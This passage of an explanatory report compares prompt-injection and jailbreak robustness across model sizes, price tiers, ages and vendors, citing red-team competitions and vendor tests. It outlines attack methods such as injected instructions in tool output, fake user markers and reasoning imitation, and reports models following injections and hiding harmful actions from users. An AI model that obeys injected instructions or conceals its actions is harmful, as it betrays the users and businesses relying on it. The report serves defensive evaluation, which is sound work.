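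Part of a large model's advantage here is that each query takes more computing power. An attacker who runs their own copy of the model pays for that power, but if they test attacks by emailing the shop, the shop pays. Larger Pythia models without adversarial training still took more attempts to attack than smaller ones, but the number was about the same across Qwen2.5 sizes.

### Jailbreaks of small chat models

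GCG strings usually look like gibberish, but many real attackers write ordinary sentences. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of attack on 59 chat models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. It used 70 harmful questions and twelve methods, ranging from asking the question directly to leading up to it over several turns of conversation.

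The study measured the effect of size with Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which is +1 if the larger of two models always has the higher attack success rate, −1 if it always has the lower one, and about 0 if there is no consistent relationship. For the average over all methods, ρ was +0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable to two methods built on long, readable jailbreak prompts, for which ρ was clearly positive: AutoDAN (+0.44), which generates variations of prompts that people have written, and SimpleAdaptive (+0.50), which adds an optimised ending to an elaborate template.

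In the StableLM 2 family, whether the larger model is more robust can depend on the attack. The table compares the 1.6-billion-parameter chat model with the 12-billion-parameter one, which Wang and colleagues tested as a larger baseline.

| Attack | Success against 1.6B | Success against 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful question | 75.7% | 18.6% |
| GCG | 68.6% | 58.6% |
| Gradual approach over several turns (Crescendo) | 45.7% | 40.0% |
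| AutoDAN | 65.7% | 85.7% |
| SimpleAdaptive | 80.0% | 94.3% |
| Average of all twelve methods | 68.0% | 51.4% |

The most effective of the twelve methods succeeds against the larger model 94.3% of the time, and an attacker with access to all of them would pick it. Someone who tested only direct questions would miss this and conclude that the larger model was four times as safe.

Some small models resisted complicated attacks because they couldn't follow them. The gradual approach succeeded less than 10% of the time against the MobiLlama family, whose replies had little to do with the attacker's question. Incompetence also kept attack success rates low for the web-browsing agents in *WASP*. Across all 59 models, those that scored higher on a test of general knowledge tended to be less vulnerable to direct questions (ρ = −0.71) but more vulnerable to the gradual approach (ρ = +0.54).

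Wang and colleagues caution that even models in one family can differ in undisclosed ways, so their correlations don't establish causation. The models are also small by commercial standards, and a model that resists jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

In an earlier study, *Systematically Analysing Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in Diverse LLM Architectures*, Heverin, Benjamin and colleagues reported the opposite, that smaller models were generally more vulnerable. In October 2024 the researchers gave 36 open models four prompts that asked for keylogger code (software that secretly records what someone types) under a pretext, such as curiosity about a film. The models complied in 56% of the 144 tests. The paper calls the prompts injections, but they are also jailbreaks.

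These 144 tests can show very little about size. About three-quarters of the models had between 6.7 and 8 billion parameters, and six of the 36 were versions of Llama 3 or 3.1 at the same size. A model that gave in to one prompt was also more likely to give in to the others, so with the correlations Heverin and colleagues report, the 144 tests carry about as much information as 60 independent ones. If the models were split into a smaller and a larger half, a gap of up to about 25 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

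Their regression has a similar problem. It predicted with 86% accuracy whether a model would give in to at least one prompt, but 31 of the 36 models did, so predicting "yes" for every model would have been just as accurate. Heverin and colleagues say that size may not be a key predictor in that analysis, although their abstract gives it a primary role.

### Injected instructions

Researchers had noticed before the current generation of models that larger models could be more vulnerable to prompt injection. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reported the results of a prize for finding tasks that show inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse at them. In one task, the prompt told the model not to follow any instructions in the text that came next, and that text contained an instruction. Performance first improved with size, then declined as the models became capable enough to follow the injected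 instruction. Some of the worst results at large sizes came from models trained to follow instructions.

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, found something similar in translation. Larger models were sometimes more likely to obey an instruction in the text they were supposed to translate. In the Llama 2 family, Sun and Miceli-Barone could avoid this by putting a single example translation in the prompt. As size increased, the chat versions of Llama 2 mostly either improved or got worse and then recovered. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had already shown such recoveries in six of the prize's eleven tasks once the models were large enough. These older results are a reason to expect surprises, but we can't use them to predict how a model released in 2026 will behave.

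Some search systems ask a language model which of several documents best answers a query, which gives people a reason to plant instructions in the documents they write. In a more recent test of such attacks, *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) first recorded which document a model chose. They then took a document it had rejected and inserted either an order to select that document or a new definition of relevance that favoured it. An attack succeeded if the model switched to the altered document. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion, and concluded that larger models were generally more vulnerable.

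This is strong evidence against the idea that small models are always less robust, because the attack is a real indirect injection and the sizes cover a wide range. However, the earlier study that Yin and colleagues set out to reproduce had an exception in one of its web-search cases, where a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters was more robust than the 8-billion version.

*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested 480 prompts on five sizes of Qwen2.5 and found no steady trend in attack success as size increased. Among the sizes that did the ordinary task well, the attack success rate rose to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters and then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. The researchers had compressed the largest model to fit it on their hardware, so the small decline may not be due to size. Llama 3.1, at 8 billion parameters, had a rate of only 27.1%, so changing the model family made a bigger difference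 than doubling the size.

Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, offer another comparison. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, inserted unrelated sentences into good answers and counted how often the score rose. It rose 0.46% of the time with a 1-billion-parameter model, 0.56% with a 3-billion one and 2.01% with an 8-billion one. A second attack edited a bad answer character by character to make it outscore a good one. The 3-billion model resisted this attack best. The attack succeeded 57.3% of the time against it, compared with 86.0% against the 1-billion model and 84.0% against the 8-billion one. The sentences inserted in the first attack were mostly not instructions, and three models are too few to establish a trend. The results mainly show that the ranking of sizes can change with the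 attack, even when the models and their job stay the same.

### Agents

There is less evidence on agents, which can act as well as write. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) took GCG strings that worked on agents running Qwen3-4B and tried them on larger models from the same family. Strings optimised for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time on the original model, 24.7% on the 32-billion-parameter model and 24.4% on the 235-billion-parameter model. For strings designed to work across tasks, the rates were 47.5%, 36.0% and 29.6%.

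The researchers interpret this as a modest gain in robustness with size, but the test favours the larger models. They had optimised the strings for the 4-billion-parameter model and kept only the tasks on which the strings worked against it. The strings would probably be less effective on any other model, including a smaller one. A fair comparison would optimise new strings for each model size with the same effort.

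*RIPA* (2026) tested injections against models that control robots and found a very different result. Every type of attack succeeded every time against a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters. An older Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters resisted the plain command to ignore its previous instructions, but followed the injection whenever the attacker disguised it with line breaks or template markers. The researchers suspect that the small model had learned to recognise familiar attack phrases. The two models also come from different Llama versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

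The LessWrong test mentioned earlier includes a better-matched pair. Fisher, who works alone, tested OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, which have 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each model received weather tool output containing an instruction to reply with a code word. In some versions, fake markers made the instruction look as if it came from the user. Both models followed it in 80 of 90 attempts. In a separate test with a refund tool, the smaller model issued a fraudulent refund in four of nine attempts and the larger one in five.

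Size could still matter despite the identical scores. With 90 attempts per model, chance could hide a difference of about nine percentage points. Some attempts repeated the same injections, so the hidden difference could be even larger. Both models also failed so often that the test could hardly have shown one to be worse. Weaker attacks might reveal a difference, but harder ones wouldn't help with this problem.

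In Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, by contrast, the attack success rate fell from 94% for the smallest model to 83% for the middle one and 34% for the largest. Fisher thinks developers put more work into protecting their flagship models. Dziemian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about training recipes. In the same test as the Nemotron models, a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters resisted all 90 attempts, while a Mistral model with 675 billion failed to resist 80. Fisher notes that the largest open models use only some of their parameters for each token, so total size can exaggerate the difference between two models.

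### Why size can help and hurt

Two effects of size could explain these conflicting results. A larger model may be better at recognising whose instructions it should follow, which protects it, but it is also better at carrying out any instruction it reads, including an attacker's. *CoDeL* (2026), which tested a defence for agents on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, suggests that larger models might detect a suspicious change of direction sooner but also be more easily swayed by a plausible-sounding instruction. The paper leaves the overall effect of size open.

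*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) provides some direct evidence for the protective effect. It gave eight models conflicting instructions about format or style, one from the operator and one from the user. In the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave more weight to an instruction because it came from the operator. Other models favoured the user or were unaffected by the source.

*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also found that the effect of size varies between model families. It divided a model's score when a lower-priority instruction conflicts with its task by its score without a conflict. A model that scored 90 without a conflict and 45 with one would have a ratio of 0.5. From 3 to 70 billion parameters, Llama models became much better at following instructions, but their ratio hardly changed. The ratio rose slightly with size for Mistral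 models and was lower for the larger Qwen model. Neither study put the conflicting instruction in a stranger's email, so both test only part of what a model in an exposed role needs.

Recognising an attack may not be enough either. In Fisher's test, a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model showed in its thinking that it had recognised the injection in 62 of 86 trials, but it still complied in 39 of those 62. Fisher believes the model often guessed that the tester wanted it to comply. If so, the result may overstate how often the model would obey a real attacker, but it still shows that a model can recognise an injection and follow it anyway.

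The two effects fit into a simple formula:

attack success rate = chance that the model can carry out the instruction × chance that it follows the instruction if it can

Invented figures show how the rate could rise and then fall as models grow.

| Model (invented figures) | Can carry it out | Follows it if it can | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Medium | 90% | 70% | 63% |
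| Large | 100% | 30% | 30% |

A researcher who compared only the small and medium models would conclude that size makes models weaker, and would conclude the opposite from only the medium and large ones. For a model that already handles the shop's email, the first factor in the formula is close to 100%, so the formula suggests that the results that matter most for the shop are those on how likely the model is to follow a stranger's instruction. In the experiments, this likelihood depends at least as much on training as on size.

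### Teaching a small model to resist

If training matters that much, a developer might be able to pass a large model's robustness on to a small one through distillation, a common way to make small models by training them on text that a larger model has written. Wang and colleagues found that the small model's robustness depends on what the text covers. Jailbreaks succeeded 28.9% of the time on average against a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They succeeded 6.7% and 1.6% of the time against two models of the same size whose training text also included reasoning about safety.

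The comparison suggests that small size doesn't prevent a model from learning to refuse, but refusing isn't enough against indirect injection. If the shop's model refuses to process every email that looks suspicious, a stranger can stop it from answering customers. The model has to ignore the injected instruction and still use the rest of the message. In the agent tests by Nguyen and colleagues, no model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of runs, so their robustness figures barely measure refusal.

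A small model can also learn from attacks on itself, without a larger teacher, but the training examples have to resemble the attacks it will face. Tamber and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model that ranks search results. Before training, inserting an unrelated sentence raised a document's score 21.1% of the time. Training against token swaps left that rate at 21.8%, while training on inserted sentences cut it to 0.20%. Wang and colleagues found the same limit with jailbreaks. Adversarial training on three small models reduced the average success rate from 58% to 10%, but offered almost no protection against jailbreaks that build gradually over several turns.

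Training an agent on more example attacks doesn't necessarily make it harder to hijack. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two automated tools that learn to write injections by trial and error. Against agents running Qwen3-4B on the same practice tasks, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that this produced 7,132 working attacks from PISmith and 4,282 from RL-Hammer. The researchers then trained one copy of the agent on each collection and tested both copies with three new attack methods. The most effective method hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the other copy in 27.5%.

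He and colleagues think PISmith kept rewording a few successful tricks, such as telling the agent it had already finished the user's task. Training on thousands of versions of one trick may protect against little else. The difference, 19 of 40 tasks against 11, could be chance on its own, but Zorz reports the same pattern in three of the four set-ups. The experiment compares two training collections, so it doesn't show that adversarial training made the agent worse than no training.

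To get more varied examples, He and colleagues built a tool that breaks successful attacks into reusable components and earns an extra reward when the existing components can't explain a new attack. They also trained the agent to keep working on the user's task while ignoring the injection. After training, attackers who could revise their injections about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of 40 tasks against each of the three models tested this way. The researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks worked on them before training. Qwen3-4B's completion rate on ordinary tasks also rose slightly, from 61.86% to 64.95%, so it didn't become robust by completing fewer of them.

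An attacker who succeeds on 10% of the hardest tasks is still a serious problem for a busy inbox. But the gain came without adding parameters, so running the model on each email wouldn't cost more unless the model also wrote more text. That fits the earlier estimate that better training would cost far less than upgrading.

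## Attack tests on commercial models at different prices

The shop can't train the model it rents, so it has to choose from those that developers sell, which it can compare by price, age and test results. Several groups have attacked these models, and their results show whether attacks succeed more often against the cheaper ones.

### The Gray Swan competition

Dziemian and colleagues ran their competition for Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them. Over three weeks, participants made about 272,000 attempts against the 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The scenarios involved agents that call tools such as an email program, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer using screenshots. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its reply. The website gave the models random names for each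 participant, so nobody could target the ones reputed to be weak. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their safeguards.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose as price fell, from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. This fits the claim, but Haiku ran with thinking switched on and the other two ran without it, and thinking can change how robust a model is. A few skilled participants also had a large influence on the results.

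The gap between the three Claude models partly reflects how often their replies hid the attack. When Haiku took the harmful action, its reply also met the scenario's conditions, mainly concealment, 41.9% of the time, compared with 37.1% for Sonnet and 23.7% for Opus. Dividing the success rates by these shares suggests that the models took the harmful action in about 3.1%, 2.7% and 2.1% of attempts. These estimates are approximate because some scenarios checked only the action or only the reply. These rates, which are closer together, are more relevant to the shop, because if its model emails five customers' addresses to a stranger, the damage is done whether or not the model mentions it afterwards.

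A difference this small would rarely justify an upgrade. Moving from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 would have cost an extra $0.006 per example email and prevented harmful actions in about 0.4% of attacks. Under the earlier break-even assumptions, the upgrade pays for itself only if a compromise costs more than about $150,000.

The pattern disappears across developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not a budget model, did worst of all. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than Nova 1 Premier, which came from a higher tier but an older generation. Dziemian and colleagues also compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust (r = −0.31), but this would account for only about a tenth of the variation between models. With so few models, a correlation at least that strong would turn up by chance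 about 30% of the time (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

Attack success also depended on the type of work. Gemini's poor result came largely from computer use, where attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time, compared with 8.9% in tool use. It would still have come last without the computer-use scenarios, but by a smaller margin. The tool-use figures are therefore more relevant to a shop whose model reads only text. For nearly every model, attacks succeeded more often in tool use than in the other two settings.

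After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. Attackers can therefore reuse an attack developed on a robust model against weaker ones, but an attack developed on a weak model will probably fail against a robust one. If cheap models are the weaker ones, they are vulnerable both to attacks developed on weak models and to attacks developed on robust ones.

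### Conflicting results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched three tiers of GPT-5.6 at the same time, which should make them a good test of the claim. The table lists their launch prices, which Willison quotes from OpenAI's announcement, and attack success rates from three tests.

| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens read and written | $1 and $6 | $2.50 and $15 | $5 and $30 |
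| Anthropic's test: attacks written by people, within 15 attempts | 43.9% | 30.4% | 20.0% |
| OpenAI's test: attacks by GPT-Red, per attempt | 2.94% | 3.32% | 3.77% |
| OpenAI's test: known attacks on search and function calls | 10.3% | 5.4% | 9.0% |

The cheapest tier is the weakest in Anthropic's test, from its Opus 5 system card, but the strongest in OpenAI's test with GPT-Red. In OpenAI's test with known attacks, Terra does best and Luna does slightly worse than Sol. The last row shows the share of attacks that succeeded, calculated from the share each model resisted in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The GPT-Red figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), which reported them after OpenAI added the results to its card in August.

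Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition with 28 new scenarios, selecting attacks that worked on several targets. People wrote the attacks in early 2026 for other models and couldn't tailor them to GPT-5.6, which didn't come out until the summer.

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). It receives a goal, such as stealing private data, and one place where it may insert text, such as an email that the target will read. It writes an injection, tries it on the target and revises it based on what the target did. During training, OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red when an attack succeeded and rewarded the targets when they resisted and still finished the user's task, so GPT-Red had to find new attacks as the targets improved.

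The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, is much stronger than a typical participant in the competition. It found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the recreated 2025 scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). A low success rate for GPT-Red is therefore stronger evidence that a model is robust than the same rate for a fixed list of attacks.

But OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The scenarios in this test differed from the training scenarios, but the attacker was the same, so the models may have learned to recognise patterns in its attacks. Wallace and colleagues also ran tests using GPT-Red's strongest attacks or whole types of task that they had left out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks in those tests. The robustness figures in the table therefore depend heavily on which attacks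 OpenAI chose.

Two things might explain why Luna did better than Sol against GPT-Red. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and some of the attacks it often uses are elaborate, such as inserting text that the target treats as its own reasoning. These attacks may work better on large models. Luna may also fail to carry out some of the attacker's more complicated instructions. Both explanations are guesses, and the difference between 2.94% and 3.77% is small enough that a different set of scenarios might reverse it.

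Fixed lists of attacks have the opposite weakness, because they can go out of date. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition on GPT-5.6, none worked, although the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success. The newer attacks in Anthropic's test worked on Sol 3.1% of the time. Someone who tested Sol with only the older list would have concluded that it was immune to human attackers.

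The number of attempts is the most visible difference between the two developers' tests, but it can't explain the whole conflict. Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1% in Anthropic's test is close to the 3.77% that OpenAI measured. If every scenario were equally easy to break, Luna would need a single-attempt rate of 3.8% to reach 43.9% within fifteen attempts, because 1 − 0.962^15 is about 0.44. If some scenarios are easier than others, the average rate has to be higher, so 3.8% is a minimum. That minimum falls to about 3.2% if the fifteen attempts are always different attacks from a stock of about 40 per scenario. Either way, Luna was weaker than Sol on single attempts too. Terra's minimum is 2.4%, so it could have been more or less robust than Sol on a single attempt.

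Safeguards may have helped the more expensive tiers in Anthropic's test. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models through their public endpoints, which may have had safeguards running, whereas Wallace and colleagues left such safeguards out when they tested GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red. OpenAI says in its card that it runs new classifiers on Sol and Terra, but not Luna, which monitor the model and can stop an answer on sensitive topics. The classifiers probably wouldn't stop an injected request for a refund, which looks ordinary, but they might stop an injection that tries to install malware.

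Both developers also stood to benefit from their own results. Anthropic was showing that Opus 5 is more robust than its rivals, and OpenAI was showing that training with GPT-Red works. Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks that succeeded against its own models, so Anthropic could have trained Claude models on similar attacks, which might exaggerate its lead. This doesn't explain the order of OpenAI's tiers, though, and Anthropic has no obvious interest in making Luna look worse than Sol.

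Anthropic's ranking is probably the better guide for a shop that receives email from strangers, because the attacks behind it came from many people rather than from a program that OpenAI had already used in training. The evidence would be much stronger if someone who doesn't sell models tested all three tiers with the same safeguards and new attacks for each.

### What repeated attempts reveal

The attacks that succeeded against Sol cluster in certain scenarios, and a simple pattern fits both its single-attempt rate and its rate within fifteen attempts. Suppose attacks succeed 14% of the time in 22% of the scenarios and never succeed in the rest. Then

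single attempt: 0.22 × 0.14 ≈ 3.1%

within fifteen attempts: 0.22 × (1 − 0.86^15) ≈ 20%

In a set of 28 scenarios, that would be about six that can be broken and 22 that can't. Real scenarios surely vary more gradually, but the example shows how an average can mislead. The shop has only one set-up. If that set-up resembles the six weak scenarios, an attacker who sends five emails has about an even chance of success, and one who sends fifteen has a 90% chance. All of these attacks will fail if it resembles the other 22.

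If Luna follows the same pattern, about half of the scenarios would be breakable, and a single attack attempt would succeed about 7% of the time. Upgrading from Luna to Sol would then make about a quarter of possible set-ups safe from these attacks and do little for the others. The average improvement would be almost 4 percentage points, close to the 3 points in the earlier break-even example. At launch prices, the upgrade would pay for itself if a compromise cost the shop more than about $35,000. In OpenAI's GPT-Red figures, however, Sol lets slightly more attacks through than Luna, so by that measure the upgrade would have no security benefit.

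The same calculation shows a clearer difference between Opus 5 and Sol than comparing their averages would. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. These rates would fit one breakable scenario out of 28, with a 6% chance of success per attempt, but the estimate is loose because the 0.2% is rounded. A shop that chose Opus 5 would probably face fewer attackers who could succeed by trying again.

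### When the cheaper Claude model does better

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 also compares the company's model tiers against stronger attackers in coding, computer use and browsing. The coding and computer use tests used Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error, with 200 attempts per scenario. For browsing, professional attackers wrote the injections, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The table shows the results with thinking on and without safeguards. Sonnet is the cheapest of these tiers, and Mythos is the class above Opus.

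| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, per attempt | 0.31% | 0.56% | 0.45% |
| Coding, scenarios broken at least once | 7 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Computer use, per attempt | 2.25% | 0.54% | 0.82% |
| Computer use, scenarios broken at least once | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Browsing, per attempt | 0.93% | 3.70% | 29.7% |
| Browsing, scenarios broken at least once | 9 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 71 of 129 |
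| Gray Swan attacks, within 15 attempts | 5.9% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Sonnet 5 does best in browsing and coding but worst in computer use and on the Gray Swan attacks. The browsing results are strong evidence that paying more doesn't always get a buyer a more robust model. In that setting, attacks succeeded about 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5, and attackers succeeded in more than half of the Mythos 5 scenarios. In coding, the attack success rate against Mythos 5 was 0.45%. A model can evidently be very robust in one setting and weak in another, so a single robustness figure for each tier would leave out most of what a buyer needs to know.

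Most of the other differences could be due to chance. In coding, about 25 and 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.31% and 0.56%). That difference would be clear if the attempts were independent, but the successes cluster in certain scenarios. If every attempt against Opus 5 had the same 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would break about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade broke only 13. With so much clustering, we can't tell from 7 and 13 broken scenarios which model is more robust. The same is true of 1 and 4 out of 14 in computer use.

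The comparison between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in browsing also depends on the measure. Attempts succeeded four times as often against Opus, but attackers broke almost the same number of scenarios, 11 and 9, because Opus was much easier to break repeatedly in a few of them. The number of broken scenarios is the better measure for a role that faces one persistent attacker, but the rate per attempt matters more if thousands of unrelated attackers each try once.

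These tests also differed in how the attacks were developed. For coding, Anthropic had Shade improve its attacks against an earlier set of models and then tried them on the new ones, so no new model faced an attacker that had adapted to it. For computer use, Shade improved its attacks directly on the test scenarios. The browsing attacks were finished before the test began. A model may have done well in one of these tests only because the attacks were poorly suited to it.

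The *INFUSE* tests produced a similar result for an older pair of OpenAI models. Attacks succeeded less often against the cheap GPT-5-Nano than against GPT-5. GPT-5-Nano also failed often at ordinary work, but that explains only part of the gap. Dividing each model's attack success rate by the share of ordinary tasks it completed gives 12.9% for GPT-5-Nano and 28.4% for GPT-5. This adjustment assumes that the attacker's tasks are about as hard as the user's. If they are harder, incompetence could explain more of the gap.

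Differences between developers can be larger than those between tiers. In Anthropic's Gray Swan test, the most robust model from any other company was Muse Spark. Its attack success rate within fifteen attempts was 16.5%, nearly three times that of Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 also did better than OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI persists in their current mid-priced and cheapest models, buyers couldn't tell from the price, because the two companies charge the same at each of those tiers.

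### Have the newest cheap models caught up?

Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, a year after Haiku 4.5. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls it the most resistant Haiku so far. It largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in computer use through a graphical interface.

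The shop only needs a model to read and write text, so if most successful attacks on Haiku involve screenshots, the remaining gap between Haiku and the more expensive models in reading email may be small. A company whose model clicks through a web-based customer system has more reason to pay for Sonnet or Opus.

The match with the frontier models is weaker evidence than it appears, however. In the earlier coding test, all three fifth-generation Claude models had attack success rates between 0.31% and 0.56%. When attacks almost never work, a less robust model can look as good as a more robust one. Anthropic has retired one Gray Swan benchmark because its models had nearly perfect scores. Haiku falls behind on the current benchmark, which still shows differences between models.

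OpenAI's results have the same limitation. Sol, Terra and Luna all resisted at least 99.9% of known attacks hidden in connectors, which link a model to services such as Gmail. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updated versions released that August, Sol and Luna again did about as well as earlier models on this test, even at their lowest thinking setting. Known attacks on search and function calls still succeeded 5 to 10% of the time, but a buyer who saw only the connector scores would find no reason to pay for a higher tier.

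The expensive models are improving too, so a better cheap model doesn't necessarily close the gap. Anthropic reports in its card for Opus 5.5 that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison. Pogorelec notes that Haiku 5.5 refused about 82.6% of malicious computer-use requests, a higher rate than Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. Ranking the models' robustness to injection by these refusal rates would therefore put them in the wrong order.

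Buyers could easily make that mistake. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for 78 model releases. The three benchmarks featured on its front page cover jailbreaks for chemical weapons, jailbreaks for biological weapons, and agents that cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4% rate on the chemical benchmark, and Gemini 4 Neon has a 5.7% rate. These figures matter for public safety, but the shop can't use them to determine which model would send customer records to a stranger.

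### Age compared with price

If age predicts weakness better than price does, the shop should worry more about using an old model than a cheap one. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 allow a direct comparison of age and price. The middle column shows the effect of replacing Opus 4.8 with a newer model in the same tier. The last column shows the effect of moving from Sonnet to Opus within the same generation.

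| Test | Newer: Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Dearer: Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, per attempt | 7.03% to 0.56% | 0.31% to 0.56% |
| Computer use, per attempt | 7.14% to 0.54% | 2.25% to 0.54% |
| Browsing, per attempt | 31.5% to 3.70% | 0.93% to 3.70% |
| Gray Swan attacks, within 15 attempts | 5.5% to 2.0% | 5.9% to 2.0% |

The newer Opus did better in every test, by a factor of 13 in coding and computer use. The more expensive tier did better in only two of the four tests. On the Gray Swan attacks, moving to the newer model and moving to the more expensive tier helped by about the same amount, so age clearly predicts more than price only in the other three tests.

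Sonnet 5 is cheaper than Opus 4.8 and from a newer generation. Attacks succeeded 23 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5 in coding, 3 times as often in computer use and 34 times as often in browsing. On the Gray Swan attacks, the two models were almost equal. A company that kept Opus 4.8 because of its higher tier would have paid more for a model that was less robust in most of these tests. A new generation doesn't guarantee robustness, however, since Mythos 5 did nearly as badly as Opus 4.8 in browsing.

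Google's newer model also resisted attacks better than its older one. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the successful competition attacks, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The test favoured Gemini 3 Pro because some of the attacks had been chosen for working on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this explains only part of the gap. Each model contributed at most nine attacks per scenario, so at most 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If we remove 369 attacks and assume that all of them worked again, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on the rest is still about 36%.

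Whether OpenAI's cheapest new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, is more robust than its older models depends on the test. In OpenAI's own test of known attacks on search and function calls, 10.3% of attacks worked on Luna, compared with 57.7% on GPT-5.1 and 30.3% on GPT-5.4, the main models of earlier generations. In Anthropic's test with the Gray Swan attacks, the success rate within fifteen attempts was 20.8% for GPT-5.5, the previous flagship. The rate was almost the same for Sol but more than twice as high for Luna. A shop that switched from GPT-5.5 to Luna to save money would therefore have become safer according to the trend in OpenAI's test, but more vulnerable according to Anthropic's.

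Newer models do better partly because developers train them on attacks that worked on older ones. An early version of GPT-Red discovered an attack that imitates the target's thinking. It succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which had received further training. GPT-5.1 never received that training, so attackers can still use the trick against any company running GPT-5.1.

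This also makes old models look worse in tests. Most test attacks come from people or programs that practised on older models, and developers may have trained the newest models on similar attacks. The newest models' advantage may shrink once attackers have practised on them for a few months. A fair test of age would give attackers the same time and money to develop new attacks against each model. In the 2025 competition, most of the models faced the same attackers at the same time, and Nova 2 Lite still did better than the older Nova 1 Premier.

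Moving up a tier costs more on every message, but moving to a newer model in the same tier can cost less. When Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5, the price of processing the shop's example email fell by 90%, and Anthropic says the new model resists injection better. A shop trying to save money would have switched immediately. The company most likely to be running a weak model is therefore one that chose a cheap model in 2025 and hasn't reconsidered since.

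## Experiments on cheaper ways of running the same model

A company can cut costs without changing models. It can have the model think less before answering. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it can also compress the model to fit on cheaper hardware. Either change might make the model easier to manipulate, and neither would show up in a record of which model the company uses.

### OpenAI's early experiments on thinking

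Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. They varied how much thinking they requested and how hard the attacker tried. They didn't train the models against the attacks in the study.

Most of the tasks had unambiguous answers, so it was clear whether an attack had worked. In one set, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted it to answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by seven. One method filled the block with examples in which the attacker's answer appeared to be correct. For any given number of examples, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model thought longer.

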